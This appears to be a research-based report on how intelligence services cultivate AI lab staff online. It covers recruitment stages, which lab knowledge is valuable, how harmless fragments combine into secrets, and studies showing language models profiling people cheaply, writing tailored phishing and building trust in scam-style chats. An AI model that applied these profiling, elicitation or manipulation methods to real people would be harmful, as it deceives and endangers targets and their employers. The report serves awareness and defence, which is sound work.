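# Why AI researchers and engineers are targets for online cultivation by intelligence services

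## What online cultivation is and how an approach proceeds

Online cultivation means gradually building a relationship with a person over the internet to obtain information from them or recruit them. Intelligence services do it through professional networks, job boards and email, usually under a pretext, which is a false but plausible reason for the contact, such as a consulting job. In 2018 the United States publicly accused China for the first time of using LinkedIn to recruit Americans, according to *Covert Connections*, by the US Air Force officer Caleb Lisenbee. Most published government warnings concern soldiers, diplomats and civil servants. The people who build advanced AI also know things that foreign governments want, but most of them work outside the system of security clearances and briefings for which officials wrote those warnings. Despite the number of warnings, it is hard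 to establish how far the same methods reach AI researchers and engineers.

Many of these people work at a frontier AI lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable AI models. Research scientists devise and test training methods. Engineers build the software that trains a model across thousands of chips and serves it to customers. Security staff guard the systems, and other teams test models for dangerous behaviour, write policy, sell the product or hire. Data contractors are outside companies that supply labs with human-written training data, ratings or tests. A spy might want the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A spy might also want an algorithmic secret, an unpublished method that makes training cheaper or models better. Such a method is often short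 enough to remember, so someone who knows it can reveal it in a conversation.

### Telling cultivation from its neighbours

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) describes cultivation in *Foreign Interference and You* as building long-lasting relationships with chosen people in order to manipulate them. According to its longer 2021 guide, *Foreign Interference Threats to Canada's Democratic Process*, cultivation starts when someone whose tie to a foreign state is not apparent makes a simple introduction, often over a shared interest. The goal is recruitment, though that may come later. CSIS wrote the guide with politicians and their staff in mind, but the description could apply to a target in any job.

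CSIS treats elicitation as a separate technique from cultivation. Elicitation means drawing out information through seemingly ordinary conversation, so that the speaker doesn't notice what is being collected. A questioner might say something wrong in the hope of being corrected, or share a confidence in the hope of getting one back. *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a research security sheet from the SECURE Center, lists trade secrets and research details among the things people give away like this. A cultivator will probably use elicitation, but it also works on a stranger in a single conversation.

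Phishing requires much less patience than cultivation. The sender wants a password or access to a device, and one click can be enough, so CSIS classifies it as a cyber attack. Some fake job offers belong in the same category. *Help Wanted* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes a financially motivated Vietnamese group that posted fake vacancies on real job sites to reach people in digital advertising. The group used the vacancies to deliver malware and steal credentials, without needing to befriend the applicants, and then hijacked corporate advertising accounts.

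Cultivation can be hard to distinguish from phishing in practice. Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received offers from two supposed consultancies after publishing an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. A "William Harrison" offered $300 per article, then moved to WhatsApp, where his account showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. A "Gregory Thompson" asked for professional insights on a draft report and sent a link to it. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had earlier used to steal information, so this second approach may have been phishing from the start, although it began like cultivation.

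Online cultivation differs from getting a spy hired under a false identity. In cultivation, a recruiter using a false identity approaches a genuine employee with real access. By contrast, the security company Exabeam hired a North Korea-linked applicant who had passed its technical tests, a video interview and the usual checks, according to TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline*. Unusual activity on the person's laptop soon exposed them.

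Lawful market research is the hardest legitimate activity to distinguish from online cultivation. Lisenbee reproduces a LinkedIn message that offered a paid phone call of about an hour with a client who was "researching security solutions", at a typical rate of $200 to $300 an hour. Lisenbee took it for a hostile approach. It may have been one, but an expert network could have sent the same message for an ordinary client. Expert networks are firms that arrange paid conversations between clients, often investors, and people with industry knowledge. The two approaches differ in who the client is and what the client will ask for later, and the recipient can see neither.

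False recruitment can also be hard to tell from ordinary hiring. *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), lists signs of a false recruiter: pay too high for the role, heavy flattery, very quick replies, and a hiring and payment cycle of a few weeks instead of several months. These signs are useful to civil servants, whose real employers tend to be slow, but they would be much less reliable in a field where genuine recruiters are also fast and generous.

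### The stages of an approach

The fullest recent official account of the method is *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a short bulletin that the FBI issued on 3 June 2026 with its counterparts in the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The agencies attribute the activity to China's military intelligence services and divide it into five steps. Two other accounts differ more in how they divide the process than in what they describe. CSIS uses four steps in its own text beneath the Canadian copy of the bulletin. Lisenbee gives the traditional cycle for acquiring a spy, which also has five steps but continues through managing the informant and ending the relationship.

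The first step is choosing a target. In the CSIS account, proxies working with the intelligence service identify and research people, then make the classic unsolicited approach under cover. The Five Eyes agencies describe a newer method, in which recruiters post job adverts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the résumés they receive by the likelihood of access to sensitive information. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* puts the number of adverts in the thousands. Because targets make the first contact themselves, people who are wary of messages from strangers receive no such message to alert them. The method can also be efficient. Lisenbee cites one fake advert that drew more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances.

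The next step is assessment. Any interviews are virtual, and the interviewer may ask about government contacts or, with military applicants, about their unit's activities and home base. Assessment can also look like professional courtesy. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) warned in its *BTAC Bulletin* (2025) about requests to help with a white paper or collaborate on research. Such requests flatter experts and draw out what they work on and have access to.

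Recruiters gain trust largely by faking the signs of a legitimate business. They claim to represent consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms outside China. On 10 June 2026, a week after the bulletin, the Justice Department announced the seizure of 13 web domains that it said belonged to fake consulting businesses. The operators had used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and gave recruits contracts and confidentiality agreements to sign. The quality of the deception varied. *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, notes a detail in the affidavit: one firm's supposed staff had the names of characters from the 2004 comedy *Anchorman*.

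Then the recruiter asks for a written report as a trial task, on a topic such as China's relations with a particular country, defence in the Indo-Pacific or international trade. Recruits earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. The money often comes from the account of a person they have never dealt with.

The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information for the next report, offers more money for it, and at some point moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, describes the same shift from a benign topic to sensitive questions. By the time people realise who they are dealing with, they have often already shared things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

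The last stage varies most. Recruitment may become open, as it did with Kevin Mallory, a retired CIA officer whose Chinese contacts first reached him through LinkedIn. He worked out that they were intelligence officers and conspired with them anyway, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. CSIS notes that blackmail or threats sometimes follow a long period of cultivation. In other cases, the recruit may never be told who the recruiter works for. According to CSIS, recruiters may hide this even from people they pay regularly, so that the recruit can plausibly deny having known.

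Officials combined details from many cases to describe this sequence, and there is no reason to think every approach follows all of it. The Five Eyes agencies give no figures for how many applicants reach each step.

### Why the small paid tasks matter

An early report, such as an essay on trade policy bought for a few hundred dollars, is useful to an intelligence service in several ways, and its content may matter least.

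The first task gives the target no obvious reason to refuse. Lisenbee, who calls such a task a "hook", points out that writing a short report is legal in many Western countries if it contains no secrets. The pay is also good for the effort. CSIS and the Five Eyes agencies both describe this stage as a test. The recruiter learns how much the writer knows and whether they will take money from a client they cannot identify. Each later request then needs to be only slightly more sensitive than the last one the writer accepted.

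Money is only one of the motives that recruiters appeal to, but it is the one that leaves a record. Lisenbee argues that an intelligence service can use completed transactions as implicit blackmail, and that accepting money often marks a point of no return. That seems too strong as a general rule. Someone who has summarised public news for $300 has little to be blackmailed about, and can still stop and report the contact. The service has a firmer hold on someone who broke an employer's rule against outside work, because reporting the recruiter then means confessing to the employer.

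Even a dull report can have some value. In guidance accompanying the bulletin, Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, warned that a person's insights and contacts can form "pieces of the jigsaw". The Five Eyes agencies make the same argument about unclassified facts on military strategy and installations, which an analyst can combine with more sensitive reporting. They do not extend the argument to companies, but it should hold for any organisation whose important knowledge is spread among many employees. How much each piece of information is worth depends on what the collector already has.

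### Whom the agencies name as targets

The Five Eyes bulletin does not name AI researchers, AI companies or technology workers. Its list of people at risk has three entries:

- Holders of security clearances, particularly specialists in defence, foreign affairs, and security and intelligence.
- Military personnel, including those stationed in the Indo-Pacific.
- People with indirect or peripheral access to government information. The examples are academics, journalists, freelance writers, think-tank employees and anyone with links to the "defense, security, policy and economic sectors".

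The third entry is about government information, and the adverts seek analysts of foreign policy and defence. The fake posts in the Justice Department's case were similar, with titles such as "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant". An AI engineer could arguably fall under "economic sectors", or under the opening description of the threat, which extends to anyone with access to classified or privileged information. Both documents are good evidence of a method, but they don't show that anyone has used it on the staff of an AI lab.

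Other official texts describe a wider range of targets. In its own addition to the bulletin, CSIS writes that foreign services try to recruit Canadians in sensitive positions in the public, private and academic sectors, as well as their friends and family, and lists technology among the things those services seek. The British government's *Think before you link* page, from MI5's former protective arm CPNI, lists people in business or academia with access to commercially sensitive technology or research. That description does not mention AI, but it fits lab employees well. Lisenbee includes AI, along with hypersonics and quantum computing, in a list of research fields that foreign intelligence services pursue, but the concern there is American military power.

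A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told The Record that the alleged espionage threat was "entirely fabricated" and malicious slander, and called the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence network and the real danger to peaceful countries. Daily Maverick's *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) noted that Beijing had dismissed similar claims before. Any government would deny such claims, guilty or not, so the denial is little evidence either way. Still, the bulletin offers nothing an outsider could check, since the agencies mention prosecutions, job losses and revoked clearances without naming a case. The affidavit behind the domain seizures is more specific, but it is an investigator's sworn allegation that no trial has tested, and the people who ran the websites deny that any foreign government was involved.

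### Four claims that need separate evidence

"Spies are targeting AI researchers" can mean at least four things: that intelligence services profile staff, contact them, recruit some of them, or obtain secrets as a result. Reports often shift between these meanings, and an invented case shows how the four differ.

Evidence of one stage of an approach does not show that the next stage happened. Suppose police seize a server and find a spreadsheet of 300 AI lab employees, with job titles and email addresses, including an engineer who works on training software. The spreadsheet is evidence that somebody profiled the engineer, but not that anybody contacted them. If the engineer's inbox contains a message from a consultancy on the same server, offering $400 for a short report on trends in AI chips, that establishes contact, though the engineer may have deleted the message unread. Even if the engineer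 wrote the report from published papers and took the money, believing that the client was an investor, this is not recruitment in the strict sense, which means getting a person to supply information or access knowingly. The engineer becomes a recruit if the consultant admits to working for a foreign government and the engineer agrees to carry on. Even then, no secret has passed if the first document they hand over describes a method that the lab had already published.

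A lab can also lose a secret without anyone being recruited. This would have happened if the same engineer had let slip an unpublished training method on a friendly call with the supposed investor.

Real evidence has the same gaps. Germany's domestic intelligence service counted more than 10,000 people in defence and government who were approached in 2017. Lisenbee cites this figure to show the scale of the activity, but it doesn't show how many of those people replied. The American affidavit lists seven unnamed people whom the fake consultancies recruited. However, officials use "recruited" loosely, and FDD points out that such operations can recruit people who believe the consultant is real. The CNN reporter Holmes Lybrand noted in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites* that it remains unclear whether any classified material changed hands. The FBI believes the operators acted for the Chinese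 government "wittingly or unwittingly", so they may not have known whom they were working for.

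## What AI staff know that others want

Cultivating one person can take an intelligence service months, so it makes sense only if that person knows something valuable that the service can't get more easily elsewhere. Staff at frontier AI labs have several kinds of such knowledge, but some of the most valuable can't be passed on in conversation.

### Six kinds of knowledge

| Kind | Who holds it | Can it pass in conversation? | How long it stays valuable |
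|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A few people with access to the storage systems | No, though a talker can reveal how the lab guards them | Usable for years, but the lead fades within months |
| Code | Engineers | Only the general design | Months, longer for the basic structure |
| Algorithmic secrets | Researchers, and the engineers who put their ideas into practice | Yes, often in a few sentences | Months, perhaps a year or two |
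| Know-how from practice | People who have run large training jobs | In part | Years |
| Negative results | Anyone who ran the experiments or heard about them | Yes, very easily | Until methods or computing budgets change |
| Plans and schedules | Managers, recruiters, finance, sales and policy staff | Yes | Until the announcement |

These shelf lives are rough judgements. The one for weights is based on scores that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), as reported by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 169.9. By November, the company's best released model scored 179.4 and an unreleased one scored 186.3. A thief who copied the June weights could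 still run them in November, but they would be about 16 points behind the unreleased model. That is roughly the gap on the same index between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, its first model trained to reason at length.

Stealing code also requires getting files out of the company. Code probably goes out of date faster than it used to, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure overstates the productivity gain, and new code doesn't always replace old code.

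Algorithmic secrets can be much shorter. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla correction, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text for a given amount of computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as the one lasting mistake in how developers had set up the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The mistake took years to surface, perhaps because it mattered little until training runs became huge. If DeepMind had kept the finding secret, anyone on the team could have passed it on in a sentence.

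Others also want to know how a lab chooses its training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Someone who knows how a lab filters its text may therefore be as useful to a rival as someone who designs its models. However, the experiments used no more than a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that American AI laws use to define a frontier model, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

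Know-how lets people keep a training run going when it starts to fail. Patel and Han describe much of model research as removing obstacles that appear as models get larger, such as unstable training or a shortage of memory. An experienced engineer could tell a caller how to fix one fault, but couldn't teach the judgement behind the fix in an hour. That kind of knowledge is easiest to transfer when the engineer changes jobs.

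Negative results are probably the easiest thing to give away, because "we tried that and it didn't work" hardly feels like a secret, yet they save a rival from repeating failed experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas to see which ones work, and uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Because the exponents add up to one, a rival who could skip one experiment in ten would progress about 11% faster with the same staff and chips.

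Old failures can also mislead. Many methods are scale-dependent: they help little or even do harm in small training runs but help more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A rival who trusted a failed test from two years ago might drop an idea that would now work.

Plans lose their value most abruptly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) An employee's advance knowledge of the delay would have been useful to a competitor only until that announcement. Labs also publish more of this kind of information than they used to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*,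 for example, includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power.

### Evidence that the knowledge is valuable

Algorithmic secrets are worth stealing only if methods matter a lot compared with chips. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress in recent years has been fast enough to be the main source of growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

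An older estimate, from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead credited 60 to 95% of the gains to increased computing and training data, and only 5 to 40% to new algorithms. The two estimates don't flatly contradict each other, since Epoch AI studied earlier years and counted extra training data as part of scale. Kaplan's estimate was also part of an argument against limits on AI development based mainly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and Anthropic wants regulators to rely less on training compute.

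In his data, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had practically the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5. The improvement came mainly from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. That stage also uses computing power, so ideas don't account for all of the gain. But two labs with equally good pretrained models could end up with final models of very different ability if only one lab knew how to do the later training.

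Anthropic has also acted as though such knowledge is valuable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

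Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists what METR had examined: performance data, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The list includes no weights or code. If Anthropic's explanation is right, facts employees could put into words were enough to help a competitor. The explanation is the company's own, and companies have other reasons for secrecy. But METR had the right to object publicly if redactions affected its findings, and it used that right to say how much was missing.

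Even a single number can be commercially sensitive. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that labs usually keep the amount of computing used to train a model secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that revealing even an upper limit on the computing used for most of the year's models was a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue's public importance outweighed it.

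### What a threefold saving is worth

Researchers often measure better methods by how much computing they save. A new method that let a lab reach the same capability with a third of the computing would be a threefold gain in compute efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term. Comparing that gain with the normal yearly rate gives a rough estimate of how long the same progress would usually take.

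The rate used here comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one capability scale and assumed that a model's score, C, depends on its training compute, F, according to

C = k log F + b

where k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a constant recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

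Gains of this kind multiply, so after t years of average progress the saving is 6^t. A secret that cuts computing threefold is worth the time at which 6^t = 3:

t = ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 1.099 / 1.792 ≈ 0.61 years

A secret method that cuts computing threefold would be worth about seven months. Ho and colleagues judged in late 2025 that several leading labs were probably only a few months apart, so one such secret could have closed the gap between them. A threefold saving is very large, though, and a method that cuts computing by a factor of 1.2 would be worth about five weeks.

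The answer depends heavily on the yearly rate, which nobody knows well. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, from May 2025, reports an Epoch AI estimate of threefold a year for pretraining loss and gives a guess of about 4.5-fold for overall progress. Ho and colleagues found ninefold when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. Their range around the sixfold figure is 1 to 50.

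| Computing needed falls each year by a factor of | A threefold secret is worth about |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months |
| 4.5 | 9 months |
| 6 | 7 months |
| 9 | 6 months |
| 50 | 3 months |

If the factor is 1, the bottom of the range, methods aren't improving and the formula gives no answer. The secret would then keep its value until someone else found it.

The calculation also makes four assumptions about the recipient and the future:

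- The recipient doesn't already have the method or an equivalent.
- The method works alongside whatever else the recipient does. Patel and Han offer some support for this, since the gains from data and from model design in their tests were mostly independent of each other.
- The saving is the same at the recipient's scale. This is often false. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson has one method saving a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.
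- Progress continues at a steady pace.

The last assumption looks doubtful in late 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. METR estimates about twice the earlier pace for Anthropic on well-defined tasks, and Lorica gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9. Neither figure measures compute efficiency directly, and 机器之心 notes that the improvement in OpenAI's capability scores has sped up less than the fall in its loss. But if the pace of efficiency gains had also doubled, the threefold secret would be worth under four months.

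### Can labs keep algorithmic secrets?

Researchers publish papers and change employers, and rivals can train their own models on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. This probably limits how long a lead can last. A sceptic could say that an intelligence service needn't cultivate staff, because the ideas get out anyway.

The knowledge still has value in the meantime. Distillation copies some of what a model can do, but reveals much less about how the lab built it or what the lab tried first. It also requires a model that outsiders can query. The Anthropic model that scored 186.3 was still internal in early December 2026, so a competitor who wanted to learn about it had to wait or ask someone who worked there.

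Imitation may sometimes be slow even when everybody knows what to imitate. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist asked whether the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, had reached Anthropic a year later.

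That is a conjecture, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI. However, Lorica adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right. If it is, a well-resourced lab full of experts took about a year to get the full benefit of an approach that was publicly known to exist. Inside details might have shortened that time considerably.

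A better objection is that secrets are short-lived. If cultivation takes six months and the average secret lasts seven, whatever the target knew at the first message will be nearly stale by the time they reveal it. This weakens the case for pursuing someone to get one particular method. It arguably strengthens the case for a lasting relationship, because a researcher who stays at the lab will keep learning new things, while files stolen once are not updated.

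The value of a method also depends on what the recipient can do with it. Someone without chips or an experienced team gains little from knowing how to train a frontier model. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements helped more at larger scales, so the same secret is worth less to a developer with less computing power.

This rules out many possible buyers, but not governments with large clusters and good engineers of their own. Lower compute requirements may also increase the number of possible buyers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post written after Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worries that if frontier models need no more than 10²⁶ operations, published methods could soon be put to dangerous use on clusters too small to monitor. The same would hold for leaked methods. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied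 that Anthropic had spoken only of most of its models, and that its strongest ones may have used more operations.

The final training run also uses only part of the computing power needed to develop a model. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A recipient who learns which method worked best doesn't have to repeat the search for it. For a developer short of chips, skipping that search could be the main attraction.

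Labs can probably keep a good method to themselves for some months, and occasionally for a year or more, which is long enough for a rival to want it.

### How harmless fragments add up

Suppose three people at a lab each have a friendly chat with a different stranger, and all three strangers report to the same collector. A recruiter mentions that the new cluster has 20,000 chips. An engineer complains that the chips run at only 40% of their rated speed. A product manager says the last training run took 100 days. The manufacturer's public data sheet lists the rated speed as 10¹⁵ operations per second.

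A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the collector can multiply:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

None of the three knew the training compute or would have thought they were discussing it, but the collector now has a fair estimate of it, and labs usually keep that figure secret. Even if all three were wrong by a quarter in the same direction, the estimate would still be within a factor of about two and a half of the true figure. The collector could combine the estimate with the model's public test scores to judge how efficient the lab's methods are.

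Methods are harder to reconstruct than quantities. A collector might hear that one team has abandoned an approach, that another is hiring specialists in a different one, and that a third keeps running out of a certain kind of data. These facts suggest a direction of research, but they fit many explanations. METR's evaluators at Anthropic saw the confidential evidence and could question the staff, and they still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. A collector working from scraps of conversation would usually understand less, and would need either many fragments or one person who could explain how they fit together.

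## How easily AI staff can be found and studied

An intelligence service that wants a lab's methods first has to work out who knows them. In August 2026 a British company, Zeki Data, did much of the same work for a study of the job market. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used only public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Zeki could tell what people specialised in and where they went next. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI.

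It's unclear what share of the workforce those 20,900 people represent, and Zeki may have undercounted. The analysis also leaves out managers, executives and customer-facing staff, some of whom know about release plans. Even so, a commercial firm with no special access could follow thousands of people who build advanced AI from job to job.

### What the public record reveals

Research papers are the most precise source. An author list links a name to a topic, and some papers add a note saying who collected the data, designed the model or ran the training. These lists stay useful for years. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had since left DeepMind. Newspapers report some later changes that a paper can't show. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other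 work during the preceding year.

Other sources are patchier:

- Public code repositories show what someone has built, when, and with whom. Labs keep their training code private, so an inactive account may belong to a very busy engineer.
- Professional profiles give employers, dates and job titles. Some titles reveal little, since "member of technical staff" can mean almost anything technical.
- Social media can reveal friends, travel, hobbies and opinions about an employer.
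- Recorded talks show how a person explains their work and handles questions.
- Conference programmes and event pages show where people will be, and sometimes who else is going.

The public record is a better guide to a researcher's expertise than to their access to secrets. A researcher's best-known paper may describe work for a previous employer, and someone who has published nothing since joining a frontier lab may know far more than a colleague with a long list of recent papers. A collector who relied on the public record would probably approach many people who don't know the secret he wants.

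Engineers on classified weapons programmes can't publish their results, and chipmakers treat much of their manufacturing process as a trade secret, although their engineers do appear on patents and at trade conferences. AI researchers come from an academic culture where people get hired by publishing. There doesn't seem to be a count comparing the three groups, and the gap may be smaller than it looks. The fake job advert that drew hundreds of CVs from Americans with security clearances suggests that people in secret jobs aren't especially hard to find. AI researchers differ in that they have often spent years explaining in public what they work on and how they think.

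### How well language models gather personal facts

Reading all that material used to take a person hours per target. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that profiles people starting from only a name and an employer or university. They assume a stranger would get these from a site such as Google Scholar or OpenReview, where machine learning conferences review papers, so their scenario fits AI researchers closely. The agent produced each profile within ten minutes for under $3, and the profiles were more than 90% accurate.

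In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) asked 14 volunteers to check profiles that language models had built from their LinkedIn and Facebook pages. The models got 711 facts right and 15 wrong, and missed 25, for about 16 cents per person. The study also tested whether the profiles could predict a person's preferences, which is harder than copying a job title from a web page. For each of 12 questions, the volunteers ranked four ways of engaging them, all drawn from their own profiles. The system picked their first choice 52% of the time, against 25% by chance. It did best on questions about communication, such as tone and language, and worst on personal interests.

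The volunteers also rated the models' inferences about their skills, access and career path 4.73 out of 5 on average. That score may be inflated, because people tend to agree with descriptions of themselves, especially flattering ones.

Pseudonyms offer less protection than they used to. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the identifying details and asked an AI agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. People who link their own accounts aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say most pseudonymous users would be harder to identify. In a more realistic test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of 33, as far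 as the researchers could verify by hand.

At the prices in the first two studies, profiling all 20,900 people in Zeki's analysis would cost between about $3,300 and $63,000, which is very little for a government. Engineers who were once too obscure to justify a few hours of an analyst's time can no longer assume they will be overlooked.

### Does a better profile make a better message?

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known experiment on this question in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They sent emails to 101 people recruited mainly around universities. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received emails that AI had researched and written. An email by human experts, which offered a research collaboration, also had a 54% click rate.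 Although a journal published the study only in June 2026, it is now mostly of historical interest because it used models from 2024.

A much larger field test, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, gave a less dramatic result. It was part of security training at a university and had 7,741 recipients. The click rate was about 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails that a language model had tailored using web searches, and 24.2% for emails that people had tailored by hand. However, the researchers sent only 100 of the hand-tailored emails and needed nearly 12 hours to write them.

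The people with the most public information were the least likely to fall for the automated emails, with 6.3% clicking, compared with 12.7% of those with the least. Czybik and colleagues found that when the model had a lot of material, it paraphrased and drifted off topic, which made the emails vaguer. Prominent people may also be warier, or receive so much email that they ignore most of it. The result counts against the simple argument that visible people are easy targets, but it may not last, because the researchers used small models that run on a single graphics card, and much stronger ones are now available.

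*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested which details matter by showing 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with increasing amounts of information about their jobs. When an email mentioned only the workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When the email included their name, job title, duties, a colleague and a shared project, this rose to 43.0%. Among participants who wouldn't have clicked, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% to 28%, which should worry security teams, who depend on such reports.

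These were stated intentions from people who knew the emails were fake, but their explanations are still informative. Participants were suspicious of wrong details and unexpected channels. One rejected an email about lesson plans because they don't write any. An email from a supposed colleague also raised suspicion because its subject would normally come up on Microsoft Teams. Checking the channel is little help against a false recruiter on LinkedIn, where people expect to hear from recruiters.

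### Why a click is not a relationship

Click rates don't measure how many people a patient recruiter would win over. Someone can click a link in a second, out of curiosity or by accident, but cultivation requires the target to keep replying for months, and at any point the target may get bored, grow suspicious or mention the contact to a colleague. Czybik and colleagues also say that their automated emails may not match attacks that intelligence services prepare over weeks.

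The experiment closest to cultivation comes from research on romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online before steering them into fake investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp every day for a week, without telling them that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, though the chats stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

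The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. One described the AI as "a very good listener". Only 22 people finished the study, so those percentages represent about ten people and four people. The human partners had only six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the AI. The volunteers had also agreed to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop answering.

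The experiment suggests that the slow, friendly part of cultivation no longer needs much human labour. Scam operations already separate this work from the rest. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, and in one division of about 300 staff, 87% only found victims and built trust before handing them to senior staff. An intelligence service could in principle leave the early conversation to a model and save its officers for the few people who seem promising. None of these studies tested AI lab employees, who may be better at noticing that they are talking to a machine.

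### Conferences, where talking to strangers is the point

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had 1,354 registrants in 2010 and about 26,400 in 2025, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). A regular attendee could probably recognise many of the others in 2010, but now almost all of them are strangers to each other.

Much of the conference consists of poster sessions, in which an author stands beside a printed summary of a paper and explains it to whoever stops. The 2025 conference had 5,290 posters. For 2026, when the event runs in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one author of each accepted paper a place at the site that will show the poster. Anyone interested in a paper can therefore expect to find somebody who worked on it. The organisers say that NeurIPS at its best includes exchanging ideas and finding collaborators, and an author who refused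 to talk to strangers would miss most of the benefit of going.

Conversation at a poster easily turns to unpublished work. Authors submit their papers in spring and present them in December, so the work on a poster is at least half a year old. "What are you working on now?" is a normal question, and usually more interesting than one about the poster. People looking for a job or a collaborator have good reason to answer it.

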